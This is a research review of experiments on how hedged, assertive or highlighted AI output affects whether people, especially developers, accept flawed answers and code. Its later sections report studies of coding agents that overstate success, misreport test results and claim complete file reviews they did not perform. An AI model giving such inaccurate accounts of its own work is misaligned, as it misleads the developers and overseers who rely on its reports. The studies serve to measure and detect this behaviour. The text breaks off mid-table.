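Park and colleagues' finding that hedging had no effect doesn't contradict the medical experiment. They describe their neutral tone as using words such as "likely" and "suggests", which already express some doubt. They also scattered the hedges through the explanation, where they are easier to overlook than in the opening words. In the medical experiment, about 90% of people in the hedged groups said they noticed the uncertainty.

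The tasks also differed. People usually have their own opinion about a moral question, and their agreement with the AI depended mainly on whether its verdict matched the majority view, so its tone could do little to change their minds. The medical questions, by contrast, were chosen so that most people would not know the answer.

Missing steps were the hardest flaws to notice. When the verdict was right, 31% of people reported an error in explanations with a missing step, compared with 55% for contradictions and 51% for invented details. The confident tone also reduced detection most for missing steps. This could matter for code, because many vulnerabilities are omissions, such as a missing salt or check on user input.

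### What should carry over to developers

No known trial has tested programmers on the same code with hedged versus assertive wording, although one may exist. The closest experiments with programmers, by Kaufman and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, varied explanations rather than confidence markers, so any conclusion about developers has to draw partly on studies of people answering medical and moral questions.

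The medical results are most likely to apply to security decisions that a developer doesn't know how to judge. A developer who knows little about password storage is much like a layperson asking about drug side effects. She can't tell from memory whether MD5 is acceptable, and the wrong answer looks plausible. A hedge would probably make her somewhat less likely to accept the code and more likely to look for advice.

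Wording probably matters less for ordinary bugs, since developers can run the code. A crash or a wrong result is better evidence than the assistant's stated confidence. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did.

But running the code can remove a justified doubt. If an assistant introduces the MD5 function with "I'm not sure this is right", a successful login may be enough to reassure the developer, even though it doesn't show that the function is secure. People in the medical experiment, by contrast, could search for the exact question they had to answer. A hedge that doesn't mention security may therefore prompt developers to check only whether the code runs.

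In the accounts of scientific programmers that O'Brien and colleagues collected, the number of ways people had checked AI-generated code was unrelated to their confidence in their checking (r = 0.05). So a developer who responds to a hedge with a single superficial test could feel as reassured as one who has investigated properly.

Rejecting bad code also helps less than rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer. In the medical experiment, anyone who rejected a wrong "yes" had the right answer. A developer who rejects insecure code still has to replace it, and she may write the same flaw herself, as most programmers without an AI tool did on Oh and colleagues' database task. A hedge might therefore reduce overreliance without making the finished program more secure.

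The assistant's error rate will depend on the kind of mistake. Current models usually write working code for short tasks, so random hedges about whether the code works would mostly fall on correct answers. For security, an error rate of half is more realistic on some tasks. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, most of the working programs that coding agents wrote were vulnerable. Developers could catch some of those flaws even with a badly placed hedge, if it prompted them to check the code's security.

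The effect may also not last. Kim and colleagues tested eight questions in one session, while a developer may see dozens of suggestions a day. She might stop noticing a hedge that appears on half of them, or switch to an assistant that sounds more confident. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students' trust in an AI assistant changed as they kept using it, so reactions in a first session may not be typical.

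Experience with an assistant could also make its confident wording less persuasive, but mainly when developers discover its mistakes. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident human speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. A developer soon discovers that a confidently presented function crashes, but she may never learn that another one stores passwords insecurely, so she could keep trusting the assistant on security even after it has made many mistakes.

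A trial with programmers would need to present both secure and insecure code with plain, hedged and assertive wording, and record what participants submitted after rejecting a suggestion. If each person saw one flawed suggestion, and a hedge reduced acceptance as much as the first-person hedge did in the medical experiment, from 56% to 48%, researchers would need about 550 programmers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each person several flawed suggestions would reduce that number. The largest of the four experiments that compared programmers with and without an assistant had 159 people in total.

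## Hedges that fall on errors and hedges that miss them

In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges appeared at random, so they did not help identify the wrong answers. In September 2026, Poelitz and colleagues published an experiment that compared hedges placed only on errors with hedges that depended on the model's own uncertainty. The participants, adults in the United Kingdom, judged an AI's moves in a puzzle, not code.

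### One instruction and two matching pieces

The puzzle has two players. The Helper sees a target pattern made of four pieces, and the Worker has to recreate it on a board from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar. The Worker can't see the target and the Helper can't see the 24 pieces, so they have to work out by chat which piece goes where.

Suppose the Helper types "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left", and the Worker has two pink spirals, one turning clockwise and the other counter-clockwise. AI Workers often picked a piece and repeated the Helper's description instead of asking which one the Helper meant. A Helper who can't see the board then can't tell that the wrong spiral is on it.

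The games came from an earlier experiment, reported in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). Forty people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, and they did not improve significantly with practice.

For the new experiment, 210 people read recorded games in which a person was the Helper and GPT-4.1 was the Worker. They saw the target pattern, as the Helper had. For each placement, they rated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the right piece and how confident the AI sounded. They also said whether they would proceed, have the piece changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Choosing to proceed counted as accepting the placement. Their choices didn't affect the recorded game, so the experiment measured their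 intentions rather than their behavior in a live game.

### Five versions of the same placement

The researchers randomly assigned about 42 people to each of five conditions. The placements stayed the same, and only 36% of them were correct.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the AI sounded (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
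| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| The message, the description and hedges on about half of the errors | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |
| The message, the description and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |

People who saw only the original message accepted right and wrong placements equally often. Their correctness ratings were also no better than chance at separating the two (AUC 0.50).

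About half of the drop in accepted errors, from 78% to 36%, came from the description rather than from hedging. The description did not change how confident the AI sounded. But if the Helper wants the clockwise spiral and the message mentions a counter-clockwise one, she can spot the mistake without any expression of doubt.

Adding hedges to the description lowered acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 percentage points, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). The effect was clearer on the errors that the researchers hedged. People accepted 59% of these with the description alone and 34% with the hedge (p = 0.014). Acceptance of correct placements fell by 5 points, which was not significant.

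People who saw these well-placed hedges told right from wrong about as well as people who could see the board. However, both groups rated the interaction as less smooth (3.3 and 3.0 out of 5) than people who saw only the original message did (4.1). A company that chose its assistant's wording by user satisfaction might therefore choose the version that led to the worst decisions.

### Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty

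The researchers could limit the hedges to errors because they had worked out beforehand which piece each Helper meant. A real assistant doesn't have those answers, so it needs some measure of its own uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues got one by separately asking GPT-4.1 to assign a probability to each of the 24 pieces. They added a hedge whenever the model spread its probability widely enough over the pieces, and set the threshold so that hedges would be about as common as errors.

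This signal barely distinguished errors from correct placements, with an AUROC of about 0.55 for GPT-4.1 across the recorded games. In the experiment, 29 of the 42 hedged placements (69%) were wrong. Random hedges would have fallen on errors about 64% of the time, because most of the placements were wrong.

Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of wrong placements by 7 points and of correct placements by 18 points, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.09 for the correct placements). Acceptance fell most for correct placements that carried a hedge, from 87% to 49%, though there were only 13 of these and the researchers did not test that drop separately. For wrong placements that carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% (p = 0.22).

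Like the random hedges in the medical experiment, the model-based hedges would probably do more harm with a more accurate AI. If 80% of placements had been correct and people had reacted in the same way, they would have made the right choice 71% of the time with only the description and 58% of the time with the model-based hedges. Even hedges placed only on errors would have raised the 71% by less than a point.

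Further tests with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 help explain why the signal missed so many errors. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, down to "Place the next piece", the models made more errors and became more uncertain. When they kept the instruction but added similar pieces, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points at each step, while uncertainty hardly rose. The models tended to shift their highest probability to one of the similar pieces rather than divide it among them. A model that confuses an outdated password function with a current one could be just as sure of the wrong choice, and a hedge based on its uncertainty would miss the flaw.

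The newer models had somewhat better signals, with an AUROC of up to about 0.67. For GPT-5.5, hedging the more uncertain half of its placements would have marked 68% of the errors, but also 41% of the correct placements.

Models that receive no instructions about hedging don't place hedges much better. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 25% of models' wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. Some of the questions left out a detail needed to answer them, as the request for a pink spiral did. Models mentioned the missing detail or stated their assumption in only 6% of answers to these questions.

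### What people infer from a missing hedge

A badly placed hedge could also affect how developers treat answers without one, because they may conclude that the assistant is sure of those. In the puzzle experiment, people who saw the model-based hedges accepted the errors those hedges missed 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the same errors in the group that saw only descriptions.

This 6-point increase is weak evidence and could easily be chance. Poelitz and colleagues report no separate test of it, and their experiment was too small to confirm even the 16-point drop on hedged errors. The AI sounded significantly less confident to the group that saw the model-based hedges, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong placements or how well they told right placements from wrong ones.

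The opposite happened in the other hedging condition, where the researchers hedged only errors. Acceptance of the errors they left unhedged fell from 51% to 37%. People may have concluded that this AI was often wrong and read all of its descriptions more carefully. If so, hedging some answers can make people more suspicious of the assistant in general, but it can also make the unhedged answers look safer.

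Studies of warning labels on news provide much stronger evidence that people can draw reassurance from a missing label. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 Americans which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. One group saw no labels, and another saw "FALSE" stamped on three quarters of the false headlines. The group without labels was willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. The group with labels was willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp.

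For a third group, the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines, which made it clear that unstamped headlines had not been checked. The extra willingness to share unstamped false headlines disappeared. This supports the explanation that people had taken a missing warning to mean that a headline had passed a check.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a similar side effect in a survey of 1,354 people. Labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images, and more hesitant to believe true claims shown with labelled images.

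Professionals can be affected too. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it recognized the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. In the paper's own experiment, an AI wrongly labelled four chest X-rays showing cancer as "Normal". Five radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 21% and 33% with it. An explicit "Normal" is a stronger signal than a missing mark, so the X-ray result is more relevant to an assistant that says "this is secure" than to one that leaves out a hedge.

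A person's view of their own expertise may also matter. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people financial advice from an AI, all of it sound. Some of them were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it answered "No advice available" on two of their first six decisions. On the last two decisions, people in this group who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted the advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% for their counterparts who always received advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68% with abstentions and 73% without, which was not a significant difference.

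According to the researchers, the experts' acceptance was higher because weighing up advice took less effort. The experts may also have inferred that the AI had good reason for the advice it did give. In either case, developers who consider themselves experts might accept code more readily from an assistant that is sometimes silent or doubtful, though nobody has tested this with code.

### If an assistant hedges half of its flawed code

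Developers can reasonably trust unhedged code somewhat more when the hedges fall mostly on flawed code. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 flawed, and hedges only ten of the flawed ones. Of the 90 suggestions without a hedge, 80 are right, so a developer who sees no hedge can raise her estimate that the code is right from 80% to 89%. If the assistant instead hedged at the rates reported in *Wrong with Confidence*, her estimate should rise only to about 82%, and she can't easily tell which kind of assistant she has.

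The acceptance rates from the puzzle experiment give a rough idea of the consequences. Suppose the developer would accept 57% of the flawed suggestions if none had hedges, and that a hedge lowers this rate by 25 percentage points. The total number of flawed suggestions she accepts then depends on how she treats the ten that have no hedge.

| Effect on unhedged flawed code | Hedged flaws accepted (of 10) | Unhedged flaws accepted (of 10) | Total accepted (of 20) |
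|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any code | – | – | 11.4 |
| She becomes warier of it (14 points lower) | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| No change | 3.2 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| She finds it reassuring (6 points higher) | 3.2 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The hedges reduce the number of flaws the developer accepts in every case, even if she finds the absence of a hedge reassuring. But if she does, two thirds of the flaws she accepts are in code without a hedge, which she has no particular reason to look at again.

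The benefit depends on how many flaws the assistant hedges. If it hedges a share *h* of them, each hedge lowers acceptance by *d* points, and each missing hedge raises it by *u* points, then:

change in acceptance of flawed code = (1 − *h*) × *u* − *h* × *d*

With a 25-point drop and a 6-point rise, the assistant has to hedge at least 19% of its flawed code before the developer accepts fewer flaws overall. With the 16-point drop from model-based hedges, it has to hedge at least 27%. Models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged 25% of their wrong answers, so hedges like theirs might not help. These thresholds are only illustrative because the 6-point rise they rest on may be due to chance.

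Code also differs from the puzzle in ways that could make hedges more or less useful. The Helper knew which piece was right, so a description or a hedge was enough for her to find the mistake. A developer who reads that a function "hashes the password with MD5" will notice the flaw only if she knows that MD5 is unsuitable. However, she can see the code, which makes her more like the participants who saw the board. Poelitz and colleagues did not test hedges with the board visible, so it's unclear how much a well-placed hedge would help someone who can inspect the code.

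## Marking the uncertain parts of generated code

A hedge at the start of an answer applies to all the code below it, so a developer who takes it seriously still has to find the uncertain lines. An assistant can instead highlight the code most likely to be wrong. Whether this helps depends mainly on how the assistant chooses what to highlight.

### Improbable code and wrong code

The simplest method is to highlight every token to which the model assigned a low probability. A token can be a word, part of a word or a symbol such as a bracket, and the model picks each one from many candidates.

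A low probability often means only that there were several good options. Suppose an assistant writes this function:

```python
def save_user(name, password):
    fingerprint = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    db.insert(name, fingerprint)
```

The variable `fingerprint` could just as well be called `digest`, `hashed` or `password_hash`. The model divides its probability among these names, so `fingerprint` might get only 5%, although it is harmless. The token `md5` is common in old tutorials and might get 70%. An assistant that highlights every token below 50% would then mark the variable name but not the vulnerability.

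### Thirty programmers and two kinds of highlight

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens a programmer is most likely to change. The 30 participants worked for a large American technology company and knew Python, though 16 had never used an AI code completion tool. They had up to ten minutes for each of three short exercises, such as writing a number in base 7.

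Participants started every exercise from a flawed solution by Codex, the same 2022 model as in the Stanford experiment. Each participant saw one solution with no highlights, one that highlighted the least probable tokens, and one that highlighted the tokens most likely to be edited. They could run tests on their code at any time.

To predict the edits, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the same solutions, with six working on each exercise. They then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the cut-off for improbable tokens at 69.4% so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

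In the base 7 exercise, Codex's code added an extra 0 to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that 0, while the probability-based method highlighted correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per exercise (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
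| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| Participants who ranked this version first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Highlighting improbable tokens brought no significant benefit on any measure. People were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, and rated the edit-based ones as more useful. They also added significantly fewer characters than without highlights, but were not quite significantly faster (p = 0.066). The ten-minute limit may have hidden part of the difference in speed, since 44% of participants ran out of time with the edit-based highlights and 70% did in each of the other two conditions.

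The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145), so the experiment doesn't show that highlights led to more correct code. Participants' rankings of the versions did not differ significantly either, and their comments suggest they ranked mostly by how good Codex's code had been for that exercise.

Participants mostly ignored unhelpful highlights. They left 74% of the improbable tokens unchanged when the tokens were highlighted and 77% when they were not. One participant said of these highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Participants left 35% of the tokens in the edit-based set unchanged when the tokens were highlighted and 54% when they were not.

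Several participants said they assumed code without a highlight was correct, just as a missing hedge can seem reassuring. Their edits show little sign of this. Participants left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged in the edit-based condition, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in the condition without highlights. However, the second figure includes the faulty tokens that were highlighted in the edit-based condition. A rough calculation from the paper's averages puts the rate without those tokens at about 87% in both conditions.

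### What a record of edits leaves out

The edit-based method used corrections that other programmers had already made to the same code, which no real assistant has. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the method as a best case. They suggest that companies could train a general predictor on their users' edits to AI suggestions.

The researchers point out that such a predictor would learn only about errors that people notice. If most developers leave `md5` in a password function, the predictor won't highlight it. It would also highlight code that people change for style. Developers often miss security flaws, so records of their edits are a poor guide to where those flaws are.

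Highlights also can't mark missing code. In the base 7 exercise, deleting the highlighted 0 made the program pass every test, but it still mishandled a special case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted this incomplete solution, as did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven without any. The highlights did not make the mistake noticeably more common, but the three people with edit-based highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with probability-based highlights and 7.5 for those with none. With so few people, this is at most a hint that they stopped looking once they had fixed the highlighted error.

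### Finding the lines that need changing

Other methods try to find doubtful code without a record of edits. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) describes an early one, in which the model writes many versions of the same completion and each is treated as something the user might have wanted. The method then marks the parts of one version that the user would probably have to change if she had wanted another.

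The researchers compared these marks with the code that programmers had written in 45,000 examples. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed edits and unnecessary marks, R-U-SURE reached 72 and the best method based on token probability reached 64. They did not test whether the marks helped anyone. R-U-SURE would miss a flaw that appears in every version, as the use of MD5 might.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, defined the faulty lines by testing the code. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solve programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest repair that passed, and the lines changed by the repair counted as faulty. The researchers then measured how well several methods separated these lines from the rest:

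| Method | AUROC on all problems | AUROC on functions from real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Comparing the solution with five more versions | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Asking GPT-4o for its confidence in each line | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| A small classifier trained on a model's internal activity | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.66 |

Token probability again did badly. The classifier did best overall, but for the test on functions from real projects, the researchers trained it only on the other, more artificial problems, and it lost most of its advantage. Comparing several versions worked better in that test. All of these results concern errors that tests can detect, and tests usually don't detect the use of MD5.

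Finding faulty lines is also harder than judging a whole answer because usually only a few lines are wrong (*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, 2026). Suppose one line in a 20-line function is wrong, and a method highlights 80% of wrong lines and 20% of correct ones. It will highlight an average of 4.6 lines per function, and fewer than one in five of those will be wrong.

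### Platt scaling and 24 million suggestions

Another approach keeps the model's own probabilities but corrects them. The standard correction, Platt scaling, takes a raw confidence score *s* and turns it into a new probability:

corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* × *s* + *b*))

A computer chooses the values of *a* and *b* that make the corrected probabilities fit the known outcomes of past examples as closely as possible. For example, with *a* = 2 and *b* = −2.4, a raw confidence of 90% becomes 35%, and 50% becomes 20%.

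Platt scaling can improve calibration by removing overconfidence. As long as *a* is positive, it doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same.

In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (October 2025), Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues tested the correction on suggestions that developers had seen in their code editors. The dataset had almost 24.8 million records from about 760,000 devices, covering six months of work in Java, Python and Kotlin. The suggestions came from Mellum, a small completion model made by JetBrains, and developers accepted 26% of them. The raw confidence in a suggestion was an average of its token probabilities.

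The researchers fitted one general correction to a separate set of about 20,000 code examples and applied it to the records. The expected calibration error fell from 0.301 to 0.092, and the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.300 to 0.195. However, assigning every suggestion a 26% chance of acceptance gives a Brier score of 0.192. The corrected confidence scores were much less misleading, but they were no better than this constant at predicting which suggestions developers would accept.

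A separate correction for each developer, updated as she used the tool, did slightly better, beating the constant forecast by 2.0% on average. The gain was 0.9% for the least active users and 2.4% for the most active. When the researchers fitted a separate correction to each developer's work on each project, the predictions were 4.0% worse than the constant forecast where there was little data and 1.2% better where there was a lot. Personalization therefore needs plenty of data, and even then the gains were small.

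### Why acceptance is a poor measure of correctness

The result doesn't rule out that the model's confidence predicts whether its code is correct, because the records contain only what developers did with the code. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that developers may reject a correct suggestion because they prefer another solution, or accept an incorrect one and repair it later. Developers may also accept an incorrect suggestion and never notice the error.

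Judging a confidence signal by how well it predicts acceptance could greatly underrate it. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If developers accept code at those rates and half of the suggestions are wrong, a signal that identifies every wrong suggestion would have an AUROC of only about 0.62 for predicting acceptance.

The opposite case is more dangerous. An assistant trained to predict acceptance would assign high confidence to flawed code that developers usually accept. If it used this confidence to decide what to highlight, it would not highlight the flaws that developers already miss.

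### Colours and numbers

Koohestani and colleagues also conclude that developers prefer confidence signals that use colours rather than numbers, but the survey of 153 professionals they cite compared only two designs, both of which used colour. Of those who chose, 76 preferred highlighted lines in a panel of generated code, 55 preferred a coloured signal beside an autocomplete suggestion, and 17 wanted neither. The typical usefulness rating was 3 out of 5 for both designs, and people saw them only as still images.

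In interviews, five developers said they could not tell what to do from a confidence score alone. Interviews by Vasconcelos and colleagues provide stronger evidence against showing numbers, since almost all of their 30 participants disliked exact percentages. The participants also objected to a single score for the whole solution because it would not help them find the error. Some liked stronger and weaker shading, which would let them check the most doubtful parts of a long program first.

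These are preferences, and neither study tested whether people make better decisions with colours than with numbers.

### Marked words and scored steps in medical answers

Highlights can also make people more willing to accept an answer. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one group saw each word of the AI's answer shaded red according to how improbable it was. A second group saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and a third saw one score for the whole answer.

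People who saw uncertain words shaded gave the same answer as the AI on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. A likely reason for the rise on wrong answers is that the model was often confident in them, so many of their words had little or no shading. The researchers suggest that marking uncertainty word by word gives "local reassurance".

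The scored steps did not change agreement significantly, but they led people to follow links less often (on 32% of questions, compared with 56%). People may have treated the diagram as a check in itself. They checked less even though the diagram made them less sure of their own answers.

Shading could reassure developers in the same way about security questions they don't know how to judge. If only the variable name in a password function is shaded, developers could assume that the assistant checked the rest and found nothing wrong.

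### Highlights that come with alternatives

The tool in *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by highlighting only choices that matter and explaining them. In early tests, raw uncertainty was often high for variable names and low for popular functions that were wrong for the job. The tool therefore takes the other tokens the model could have written at each point and has a second model judge whether each would change the program significantly. It highlights the points where at least one would.

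When a developer clicks a highlight, she sees the alternatives with a short explanation of each. For a line that hashes a password with SHA-256, the alternatives include MD5, described as less secure, and scrypt, a function designed so that attacking it takes a lot of computing resources.

The researchers tested HILDE with 18 people, 16 of them students, and chose tasks for which the model tended to write vulnerable code. Each person did two tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete solutions. Participants left an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HILDE and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a significant reduction of 31%. They also took longer to accept a suggestion with HILDE, 76 seconds compared with 36.

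Every password solution written with the ordinary assistant was insecure. That assistant suggested only unsalted SHA-256, so even carefully comparing its suggestions would not have revealed a better function.

In a task about opening files from one permitted directory, participants using HILDE often chose an alternative that blocked the simplest attack. None of them chose the function that also guards against symbolic links, which are shortcuts that can lead out of the directory. One participant using the ordinary assistant fixed this after reading the documentation. HILDE users may have thought the better option in the list was good enough.

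### What highlights and sentences can each convey

Highlighting `md5` shows the developer where the problem is but not why it is a problem. Participants in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues complained about this even when the highlight was correct, because they couldn't tell whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. Developers can learn both the location and the reason from a warning that names the flaw, but neither from a general hedge.

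A sentence is clearly better than highlighting for warning about missing code. If a function hashes passwords without a salt or never checks user input, there is no faulty token to highlight, but the assistant can explain in a sentence what is missing. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest margin notes beside places where something is probably missing, which would give developers both the location and a written explanation.

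Highlights work better than written explanations when several parts of a long program are doubtful. A developer can see at once where those parts are, without having to read a list of sentences and match each one to a line. Developers who skip the explanation and look only at the code will also see the highlights.

HILDE combines highlights with explanations, but its trial had no version with only one of them. The list of alternatives may have mattered more than either, since it let developers switch to a safer function with one click.

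## Coding agents' reports on their own work

Highlights and hedges can only help a developer who looks at the code. A coding agent edits files and runs commands over many steps, sometimes for hours, then summarizes what it did. A developer who has handed over a long task may read little besides this summary before deciding whether to accept the work.

Assertive phrasing matters more in an agent's report on its own work because the developer has less to check the report against. She can compare an explanation of a short function with the code beside it, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent really "ran the full test suite". A false statement can also affect later work without anyone checking it again, because an agent that resumes the task in a new session often starts from the previous agent's notes.

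A coding agent's claims about what it did are easier to verify than a claim such as "this is secure", because the agent's log of commands and results usually shows whether they are true. An agent that didn't run the tests can report that without hedging.

### A false report that all checks passed

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case much like a false "all tests pass". An agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had finished, and Biome can print it even when it has found problems. A later check found a formatting error.

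In another case, the test did pass, but it was too limited. An agent rebuilt a plug-in and tested it with a mock, a stand-in for the program the plug-in has to work with. It then told the user that the plug-in "should start normally", but the plug-in hung on the user's next attempt. "Should" is a hedge, but the user couldn't tell from it that the agent had never tried the plug-in in the real program. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent report both what the test covered and what remains to be checked.

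*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), an analysis of 1.2 million code changes from 2025, found that coding agents added mocks to tests more often than other contributors. Because mocks stand in for real components, an agent's true report that all tests pass can still be weak evidence that the program works.

### Claims that users challenged and agents withdrew

In a study published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues examined what they call unfaithful reports, in which a coding agent makes false or unsupported claims about its own actions and results. They drew their cases from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents.

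In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for places where a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they kept, the agent misreported its own work. Objections became less common over time, but the share about misreporting grew.

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these examples of misreporting and kept the cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the agent's records and could classify 339 claims from 258 cases. A few claims fit more than one category.

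| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported "All clean" after reading one line of the output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It blamed one function for missing sound without ruling out other causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It called a new fix "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for an older version |

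In nearly half of the claims that overstated success, the agent reported a task as complete when part of it was missing. For example, an agent asked to replace MD5 throughout an application could update the registration page, miss the password reset page, and report that all passwords now use bcrypt.

Most of these agents had done real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes had not yet reached the pull request the user had asked it to update. Real test results can make a report more convincing even when they don't support its main claim.

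Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though the median was 5.6 minutes. These figures come from cases where someone noticed the problem.

### Why the admitted cases give no base rate

The 69.3% is a share of false claims that users caught and agents admitted, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstate success. The sample excludes cases where a developer believed a false report and merged the code without complaint, which are the clearest examples of overreliance.

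It may also distort the mix of categories, because a user soon notices that a supposedly finished feature doesn't work but may never question a wrong explanation of why an earlier version failed.

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 work reports, one per session, against the agents' records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. Some of these errors matter little, such as a wrong count of items on a to-do list.

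The researchers do not present 37% as the rate for the whole collection or for all coding agents. Some claims were impossible to check, and the researchers counted reports with only such claims as having no identified problem. The developers had also volunteered to log their sessions in public projects, so they may not be typical.

### Detecting false claims from the log

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, from GPT-6 Astra and their categories of unfaithful claims. It checks each claim in a report against the log of the work that preceded it. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the random sample and compared it with the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

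FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the model with the simple request, and 91% of its alarms were correct, compared with 79%. On macro-F1, which combines both kinds of error for faithful and unfaithful claims, FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%. Judging by these figures, about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful.

One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", although the user had to click a button to load more items. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the model given the simple request did not.

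The results are promising, but the researchers wrote both the categories and the correct answers, and all the reports came from the same collection of conversations. A detector also needs a log that contains the relevant evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether its alarms change what developers accept.

### Agents that did not read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) did not rely on users to notice anything. The study gave agents sets of files to review and used the logs to check which files they had read.

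The researchers tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Grok-4.6 and four open-weight models. Three of the five tasks were code reviews: a security audit of a billing service, a check of infrastructure settings and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. The other two were planning a software team's work and vetting mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The researchers told the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

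Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. A file counted as read if the agent had seen any line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have done a complete review. It did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in the remaining 19.6%. The researchers classed both false claims and undisclosed gaps as misleading. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

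The models' reports misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in 66% it did not mention that it had left files unread. A test that counted only false statements would rank it best of the twelve models, even though users in most of these runs would not have known about the unread files.

An agent's claim of full coverage was also weak evidence that it had read everything. Even if agents had made this claim in all 366 runs where they did read everything, just over half of all such claims would have been false.

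The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each task, so they could check whether incomplete reviews missed anything important.

| Coverage and final response | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read part of every file | 32.4% |
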